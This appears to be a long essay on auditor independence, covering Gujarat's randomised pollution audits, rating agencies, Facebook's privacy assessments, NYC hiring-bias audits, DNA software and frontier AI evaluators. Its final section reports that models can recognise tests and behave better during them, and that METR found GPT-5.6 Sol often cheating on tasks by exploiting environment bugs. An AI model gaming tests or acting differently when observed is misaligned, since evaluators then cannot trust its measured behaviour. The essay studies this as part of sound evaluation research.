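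The company could staff the function itself, outsource it, or appoint its own chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the last option because it lets the company restrict its most sensitive information to a few people while keeping some independence and outside credibility. Schuett foresaw that independence would still be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

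Outsiders have little reason to rely on internal audits. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders, including the public, do not regard them as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Brundage and colleagues agree that internal audit alone is not independent enough. The BCCI case shows the danger of keeping findings private, since its auditors found serious problems and for years reported them only to the bank's directors.

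In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) try to make outside checking cooperative. They associate audits with punishment after something has gone wrong, and use "assurance" for a process in which outsiders work with developers throughout a system's life and recommend improvements. The checkers interview everyone with a stake in the system, including users and people it affects, then compare the developer's practices and results with a list of good ones. The team tried this on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their opinions. The method found specific problems in both systems, but nobody had an independent count of the problems it missed, and neither system was similar to a frontier model.

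These proposals resemble the local, continuous checks that Power preferred in *The Audit Explosion*. An internal auditor who questions engineers the week before a release comes close to such a check. But Power also wanted the results to start a public discussion, which a confidential report to the board does not do. Kim and colleagues come closer to that goal by including the people an AI system affects.

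Cooperation helps most when developers want to know about their problems. An engineer will probably be more willing to report a worrying test result to a friendly colleague than to an inspector who might halt the project. But a company that is hiding a problem can use a cooperative process to look open while steering the checkers away from it. Brundage and colleagues point out that cooperation and suspicion can coexist, as with penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computers and then help repair the weaknesses.

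### Four points of disagreement

Few of these writers think audits are always useful or always worthless. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audits in finance, environmental regulation and health, and found that their designs varied widely. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account, and that outsiders can contribute meaningfully only if the surrounding institutions are well designed. Supporters of outside audits, sceptics and advocates of cooperation disagree about four parts of how these institutions should be designed.

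- *Who chooses and pays the auditor.* Scholl expects auditors to please the developers who hire them. Brundage and colleagues share the concern but think that better rules and other sources of payment can deal with it, while advocates of internal audit accept an auditor on the company's payroll in exchange for closer access.
- *What the auditor examines, and against what standard.* An auditor can test a model, inspect the whole company or check its committees. Critics of audit washing fear that an official standard will make the easiest of these look sufficient.
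- *What the auditor may see and publish.* Internal auditors may see a great deal and publish nothing. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have deep access and to publish at least a summary, and some outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies with access close to an employee's.
- *What follows when an audit finds or misses a problem.* Kim and colleagues want a finding to lead to repairs, while Fathom would have the government withdraw the licences of verifiers that fail. Scholl doubts that such penalties would come soon enough or be large enough to matter, and much depends on whether laws or only voluntary pledges stand behind the audit.

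## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Scholl's worry about auditors hired by the auditee is plausible but hard to test, because readers of a lenient report seldom know what a strict auditor would have written. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For two years they changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors, and they sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements.

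### Audits that cost less than the measurements

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) traces Gujarat's audits to a 1995 lawsuit by farmers, who sued because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. (3ie is a charity that funds evaluations of public policy, including this one.) The High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditors. They visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

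On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and a plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

The prices suggest that many auditors did not do the work. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300, and plants that disclosed their payments reported paying an average of 24,000. But a full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an auditor roughly 40,000 rupees, including travel and laboratory fees. An auditor who has agreed on the result beforehand can skip the laboratory tests and charge less than an honest competitor.

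The threat of being struck off did little to prevent this, because the board's officials thought the reports were worthless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners even asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up. Power might recognise these audits as a ritual, but they didn't produce much comfort, because officials, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The audits had still been going on for 13 years when the experiment began.

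### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- *Central payment.* A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
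- *Back-checks.* A back-check is a second, independent measurement used to test whether an auditor reported truthfully. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee did not change.

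To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings to put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor agreed with the back-checks overall.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had submitted reports. In a typical year, roughly 30% of plants didn't submit one, and the new system made little difference to that.

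### How often the auditors told the truth

The figures for particulates, the dust and soot from a boiler's chimney, are the starkest. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the back-checked plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of the plants were just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

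Auditors most likely made up the readings in that cluster. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered in the same place. Plants could also have run their filters specially for the audit, since they knew when the auditors were coming. But plants under the new system had the same notice, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the back-checks. Some auditors also seem to have reported very clean chimneys as dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring.

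The clean-report formula can be applied to these figures by assuming that every plant the auditors reported as over the limit really was. Of 100 plants, 59 were over the limit and the auditors reported 7 of them. The other 93 plants got clean reports, although 52 of them were over the limit. A reader who knew how common violations were would have put the chance that a plant was over the limit at 59% before seeing its clean report and at 56% afterwards.

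Particulates were an extreme case. Using the paper's estimates for eight air and water pollutants together, and again assuming no false alarms, the same calculation shows how much the new system improved the reports:

| | Old system, particulates | Old system, eight pollutants | New system, eight pollutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit according to back-checks | 59% | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit according to auditors | 7% | 15.5% | 33.1% |
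| Detection rate | 12% | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation despite a clean reading | 56% | 34% | 8% |

These rates are for the back-checked plants, which were not a perfectly random sample of plants under the old system because the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system. If some of the reported violations were false alarms, the detection rates were lower than the table shows.

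The choice of plants allowed a comparison of 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year. They reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but had no reason to report it under the old system, and more training would not have given them one.

Some auditors were still dishonest under the new system. They reported 39% of the plants they audited as just inside the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

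### What happened to the pollution

Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, gives this reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

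The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts in pollution, and many were still over the limit afterwards. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. Even after auditors began to tell the truth, a plant slightly over the limit therefore had very little reason to clean up compared with one at twelve times the limit.

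The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, such as the plants' long records of violations. Still, the evidence that the reform made auditors more truthful is much stronger than the evidence on how much it reduced pollution.

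### Why nobody knows which change mattered

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, with pay for accuracy added in the second year. With 473 plants, the economists had too few to test each part separately. They also doubted that some of the parts would work alone, and it is easy to see why:

- If a fund pays auditors well but plants still choose them, plants will choose the lenient ones.
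- If a lottery assigns the auditors but plants negotiate the fee, the fee may not cover the measurements.
- If auditors get a good flat fee but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the money and stay at home, or take a bribe as well.
- If back-checkers visit but plants still choose, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep winning clients until the regulator strikes him off.

Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that auditors respond to two parts of the new system, pay for accuracy and back-checks. Reported pollution at the new-system plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as pay for accuracy began. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants.

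The Gujarat experiment showed that a package including both pooled payment and random assignment worked in a market where the old audits were terrible. It does not show that either measure would work on its own.

The blog gulzar05 (2015) complained about that starting point. It argued that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are better than auditors whom the polluters choose and pay. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small building works. The complaint is fair about the direction of the result, but common sense could not have predicted its size. The blog also conceded that the study gave officials the credible evidence they needed to overcome resistance inside the board. The complaint has more force when people apply the result elsewhere, because an audit market where clients pay a realistic price and somebody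 reads the reports has less room to improve.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012. Because a court had ordered the audits, the board also needed the High Court's permission, and the changes took effect only in January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

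The back-checks used in the experiment did not continue when Gujarat turned the reforms into policy. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that in 2019 the board's officials were still reading the reports themselves and had not hired anyone to go back and measure. A former official explained that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the cause was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

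Back-checks were the worst part to lose, because they gave auditors a reason to be honest even if a plant offered them a bribe. They were also how the economists discovered the lying. Without them, nobody can tell whether the 86% detection rate in the table has held or fallen back to 35%.

The available evidence since then is discouraging but not conclusive. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the audit reports of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. It found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from automatic monitors. Only six reports gave the total amount of pollution emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. The public could not see any of the reports, and CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". But readings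 from different days can differ without any dishonesty, and many of these units were power stations and refineries, not the smaller textile plants of the experiment. The state government also replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not to the total.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that call for random assignment and ban auditors from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. But the rules also list audits that a company commissions for itself among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, although that was the main lesson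 of Gujarat.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

The same conflict arises in much richer markets. A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely investors are to be repaid. The bond's seller usually chooses and pays the agency, while the investors who rely on the grade pay nothing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages and other loans into complicated bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. *Making environmental audits honest*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares the agencies with Gujarat's auditors and with the accountants who overlooked Enron's frauds.

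An agency can give an inaccurate grade without trying to please its client. The agencies may simply have underestimated how many homeowners could default at once, as an agency with no conflict of interest could have done. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues help to separate error from bias. Griffin and Tang compared a commercially minded team that graded new bonds with an internal team at the same agency that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted which bonds the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that the same companies received from two agencies, one that charged companies and one that charged investors. The grades differed more where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose. Neither study was an experiment, but honest error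 alone would not easily explain both patterns.

Some economists expect reputation to keep large, well-known auditors honest, since they have more to lose than a tiny firm in Surat. Duflo and colleagues conclude from the American experience with bond ratings, which a handful of agencies dominated, that reputation isn't enough without regulation.

The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that they would collect their fees upfront. A seller could no longer withhold the fee until it saw a rating it liked, but it still chose which agency to hire next. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors hired by those they audit.

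### METR and Accenture at the AI companies

AI companies are now choosing between similar arrangements for their evaluators. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It assessed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR therefore has no fee to lose by writing a harsh report.

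METR refuses payment from developers but still depends on them for access. It can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it, and a developer that disliked the last report could be slow to answer the next request. Running a model through thousands of long tasks is also expensive, so free use of a developer's models is worth money to an evaluator. These ties are weaker than a salary, and an evaluator with several developers to study can risk offending one of them. But refusing payment does not make METR as independent as Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors, because a plant there could not turn its auditor away.

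Personal ties are harder for an auditor to avoid than payment. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic's main arrangement is much closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays for its work directly. In September 2026 it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead a team of embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic and Accenture are each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

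Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in a new Claude model, their report could delay or discredit a product that their colleagues were helping clients to install. Paying the evaluators from another source would not remove that conflict. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it sold consulting services as well as auditing the accounts.

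Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, since the firm knows how businesses use AI. It accepts that the funding is not ideal. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, and for now plans to try several evaluators under different arrangements. These may include METR, which would use its own money. Accenture will also work for other AI developers, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic.

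Several evaluators could act as a check on one another if their work overlaps. Suppose Accenture and METR both test whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed, and only METR finds that they can. Readers would want to know why, and Accenture would have to explain the difference, much as an auditor in Gujarat would if a back-check contradicted the audit. The evaluators can't check each other this way if they examine different things or if only one can publish.

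On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting three minimum conditions for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to break the second condition.

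The letter's minimum conditions would still allow a developer to choose an evaluator and pay it a flat fee. A flat fee doesn't depend on what an auditor finds, but the findings may still affect whether the client hires the same auditor again the next year. This was an important part of what went wrong in Gujarat, and the conditions don't address it. To prevent it, somebody other than the developer has to decide who gets the next contract.

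### Pooled funding

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading AI companies pay into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

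An audit at AAL-1, the lowest level in the Brundage plan, costs up to $600,000, so even $10 million from one company would pay for at least 16. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation averages $200 million a year, so money does not look like the main obstacle to a fund. The bigger obstacle is probably that companies would have to give up the right to choose their auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie find the history of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies encouraging. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The insurance probably mattered as much as the shared funding, because an association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money if lenient inspections lead to an explosion. An AI assessment fund would lose no money when an assessor missed a dangerous flaw, unless insurers or courts made it pay.

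A fund would supply two of the four parts of the Gujarat package, because the audited company would no longer choose or pay the auditor. The fund would still need some form of back-checks, such as paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. This would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two competent teams may disagree about how to test an AI system, but it would at least expose tests that the first team reported and never ran.

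The companies could also influence a fund that depends on their goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, a company can threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though governments have conflicts of interest too. Mongabay India notes that for several of India's pollution boards, the biggest source of revenue is issuing permits to the plants they regulate.

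### What independence costs

Gujarat's lottery worked because the auditors were more or less interchangeable. The researchers could draw on dozens of certified firms, and any of them could take a water sample. Frontier AI has no comparable supply of auditors. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, most of the expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Its author hopes that a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and evaluators into it. Until that happens, a lottery may assign a developer to an evaluator who doesn't understand its systems.

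Strict rules on conflicts of interest also exclude some of the best-qualified people. Former employees of an AI company are likely to know where its problems are, but many still own shares they cannot yet sell. Koivula and Tlaie count such shareholdings as a threat to independence, along with the hope of a later job at the company. An evaluator could bar a former employee from auditing her old employer, but her knowledge would be most useful there.

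The loss of access may be an even bigger problem. Independence mainly makes auditors more willing to report problems, but they also have to find them. In an invented example, evaluators on a company's payroll, working inside it, find 80% of serious problems and report 60% of those, so they report 48% of all serious problems. Fully independent evaluators with little access find 40% and report 95% of those, or only 38% of the total. Evaluators with both access and independence would report 76%. A developer could therefore truthfully say that an evaluator with a conflict of interest is better than one who knows little about the company. But this defense makes the developer look better than it should, because the developer decides how much access independent evaluators get.

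Gujarat's plants had to admit whichever auditor the lottery gave them. A government could impose the same duty on AI developers, or a fund could make it a condition of membership. The auditors would still need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of effort, as it does with a large company's accounts, regulators might assign auditors for longer than a year. A three-year assignment would let an AI evaluator see several models through training and release. The evaluators could also become friends with the company's staff in that time, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat a few of their tests.

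## What the auditor examines, and against what standard

Auditors who are independent and willing to report bad news can still miss a problem by examining the wrong thing. Power expected this to happen often, with auditors examining an organisation's systems for checking its work instead of the work itself, which he called "the control of control". The privacy assessments of Facebook fit his description closely. Audits of hiring software, DNA software and frontier AI models fit it less well, because the auditors calculated or tested something real, but readers could learn very little from many of the reports.

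### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American agency for consumer privacy, accusing it of deceiving users about who could see their data. The resulting order required Facebook to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years. Google accepted a similar order. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), the FTC official David Vladeck predicted that both companies would have to rebuild their businesses to take account of privacy.

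Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor, the Daily Herald reported. For the period from February 2015 to February 2017, PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. But CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* pointed out that Facebook's executives had learned in December 2015, ten months into that period, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. The affair, which involved as many as 87 million people, became a public scandal in 2018.

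PwC examined a statement by Facebook's managers, which auditors call management's assertion. It said that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy programme, judged by "company-specific criteria", and that the programme's controls worked. PwC checked this by questioning staff, observing procedures and inspecting documents. It did not set out to discover where users' data went. Facebook had therefore written the claim, the controls and the criteria for judging them.

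Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, warns that such an assessment can be circular, because the auditor may certify that a privacy programme is reasonable by relying on managers' assertion that it is. She quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athletes design their own bar. Google's assessments covered seven points, including whether it had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor could confirm much of this by finding a published policy, some staff training and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue came up.

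In the redacted versions, Gray found no sign that the assessors had traced the flow of users' data inside and outside the companies, or checked whether users understood what they were agreeing to. These were the important questions at Facebook. In its 2019 complaint, the Department of Justice said that tens of millions of American users had relied on settings that appeared to share their information only with friends, when the developers of apps those friends used could collect it too. The department also said that the FTC had accused Facebook of the same conduct before the 2012 order. An auditor could have tested this by restricting one account to friends, installing an app on a friend's account and seeing what data from the first account the developer received.

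PwC may not deserve all the blame. MIT Technology Review noted that outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. But an audit that finds a problem only if the auditee mentions it will very rarely find the problems the auditee most wants to hide.

PwC did find one serious weakness. Facebook had given several phone and device makers access to its users' data. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC reported only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether these companies followed its rules, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*. Users never heard about this, and the version of the report the FTC released in 2018 left the remark out. Facebook responded to the finding by replacing the control with one that, according to MLex, required device makers to agree to Facebook's data policy but no longer required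 Facebook to check that they complied. PwC tested the new control in its next two assessments and found no exceptions.

A restaurant chain could do the same after an auditor found that nobody was doing its monthly fridge checks. It could replace the checks with a form on which kitchen managers confirm that they have read the temperature rules, and then pass the next audit without making the fridges any colder.

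This episode counts against the simplest version of Power's argument, because an auditor checking controls found a real weakness about five years before newspapers reported it. The audit failed because the auditee could rewrite the standard after a bad result.

According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete its next assessment, for the two years to February 2019, but wrote that it would otherwise have concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were not working well enough. PwC probably looked harder or judged more strictly than before, since by then the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress had held hearings, though Facebook's controls may instead have got worse after 2017. If PwC did change its approach, it could have found such problems earlier, as could the auditors in Gujarat who reported more pollution once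 their incentives changed.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to look at outcomes instead of procedures. Employers who use certain software to screen people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the software is in use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

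The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Suppose the software screens 200 men and 150 women, and advances 60 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives 1 for men and 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 for women.

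American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software gave women a ratio of 0.3 would satisfy the city's law by publishing that figure, though it might face claims under other discrimination laws.

Some software scores applicants without selecting any. In that case the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1, meaning perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

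In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, on the websites of 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove that a company broke the law, an uncertainty that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

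The audits that Gerchick and colleagues found were not all flattering. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so companies did publish some figures that could embarrass them. But it was often hard to tell what the figures meant:

- *Missing applicants.* In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the ratio for women falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If it advanced them all, the ratio rises to about 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming that all the missing applicants belong to one group is extreme, but even when they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the figure was 28%.
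- *Other companies' applicants.* An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same software. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.
- *Invented applicants.* Auditors may use test data when they have too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases the auditors made up the scores with a random number generator. Such scores will show little bias however biased the software is.

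The law also leaves out age and disability, and it lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It does not require auditors to check whether the software picks people who can do the job. Vendors claimed more than this for their audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening, although the published version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

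In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all of those were real, the department had found at most about 6%.

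The staff also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. This was a serious failure because the department relied on complaints to find violations. It also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

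### DNA software in criminal cases

A bias audit under Local Law 144 at least produces a number that readers can compare with the four-fifths rule, whereas the audits of DNA software described in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* often gave them nothing to compare the results with.

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software on samples that may contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the sample from the crime scene, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the evidence. One explanation might be that the suspect and two strangers left the DNA, and the other that three strangers did. A high ratio supports the explanation that includes the suspect. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories have used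 it in more than 690,000 cases.

A laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases. These tests are audits only in a loose sense, because the laboratory wants to use the software and some of the reports contain signs that the developer did part or all of the work. The tests are mainly meant to establish the limits within which the software is reliable. A laboratory might find that it is reliable for mixtures of three people's DNA but not five. Federal courts in at least two cases have excluded results because the sample was outside the range that the laboratory had shown to be reliable.

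In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for this testing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compares five test reports from four laboratories with the standard. All five could pass as compliant, yet none achieved what the standard's writers seem to have wanted.

Part of the problem was that some tests were too easy. In New York, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 samples that contained five people's DNA, and some of these samples gave false negatives, results that pointed away from a person who had contributed. The laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland avoided this source of error by giving the software the correct number, which an analyst in a real case doesn't have. To test accuracy, all the laboratories used samples containing only one person's DNA, which are among the least likely to cause trouble.

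The laboratories also did not say what result would be unacceptable. All five reports said that people who had contributed DNA should get a "high" ratio, but not how high. Maryland's laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16%, and false positive rates (results that pointed towards someone who had not contributed) of up to 1.3%. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though a defence lawyer might reasonably have expected lower error rates. One of New York's reports said that its false positives were "not a failure" of the software.

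None of the laboratories used the errors to decide which kinds of samples to refuse. New York's laboratory said that trained analysts would recognise certain errors and correct them, but it had not tested whether they could. Colorado's laboratory advised analysts to "exhibit caution".

The wording of ASB 018 allows all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" what happens if an analyst gets the number of contributors wrong. A laboratory can do both separately without measuring how much an analyst's mistakes reduce accuracy. It must test samples like those in its real cases, but it doesn't have to say what the case samples are.

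The researchers deliberately read the standard as generously as possible, so an official inspector might be stricter. Only the Maryland report claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five were older than the standard. But this supports one of the paper's main criticisms, that laboratories could meet the new standard without changing what they already did. Courts may still give them credit for meeting it. One federal court counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the evidence.

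The paper recommends that a standard require laboratories to state in advance which samples they intend to analyse and what performance they would accept. Each laboratory could still choose its own figures. But a laboratory that had said it would accept a false negative rate of 5% and then found 16% would have had to limit its use of the software or explain why it had not.

### Safety evaluations of frontier models

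A test of a frontier model covers only certain tasks under certain conditions, even though evaluators usually test the model itself and so seem to avoid Power's objection. An evaluator might give a model programming problems with clear instructions and automatic marking, while a customer might give it a vague goal, access to the company's email and a week to work. The model could be safe during the test and cause harm at the company. It could also fail a test that it would have passed with better tools.

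A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows its instructions in those. Evaluators will then see it break its instructions in only about 0.4% of tests, and running more tests will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. The model is like a factory that runs its filters only when it expects an inspector, whereas a false invoice in an ordinary audit doesn't change when the auditor examines it. The nearest equivalent of a surprise inspection is monitoring the model in real use, which outside evaluators usually can't do.

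These difficulties came together in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

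| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests can reliably measure |

There are good objections to all of these figures. Counting cheating as failure could make the model look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for beating the test instead of doing the task. Leaving it out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours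 or more.

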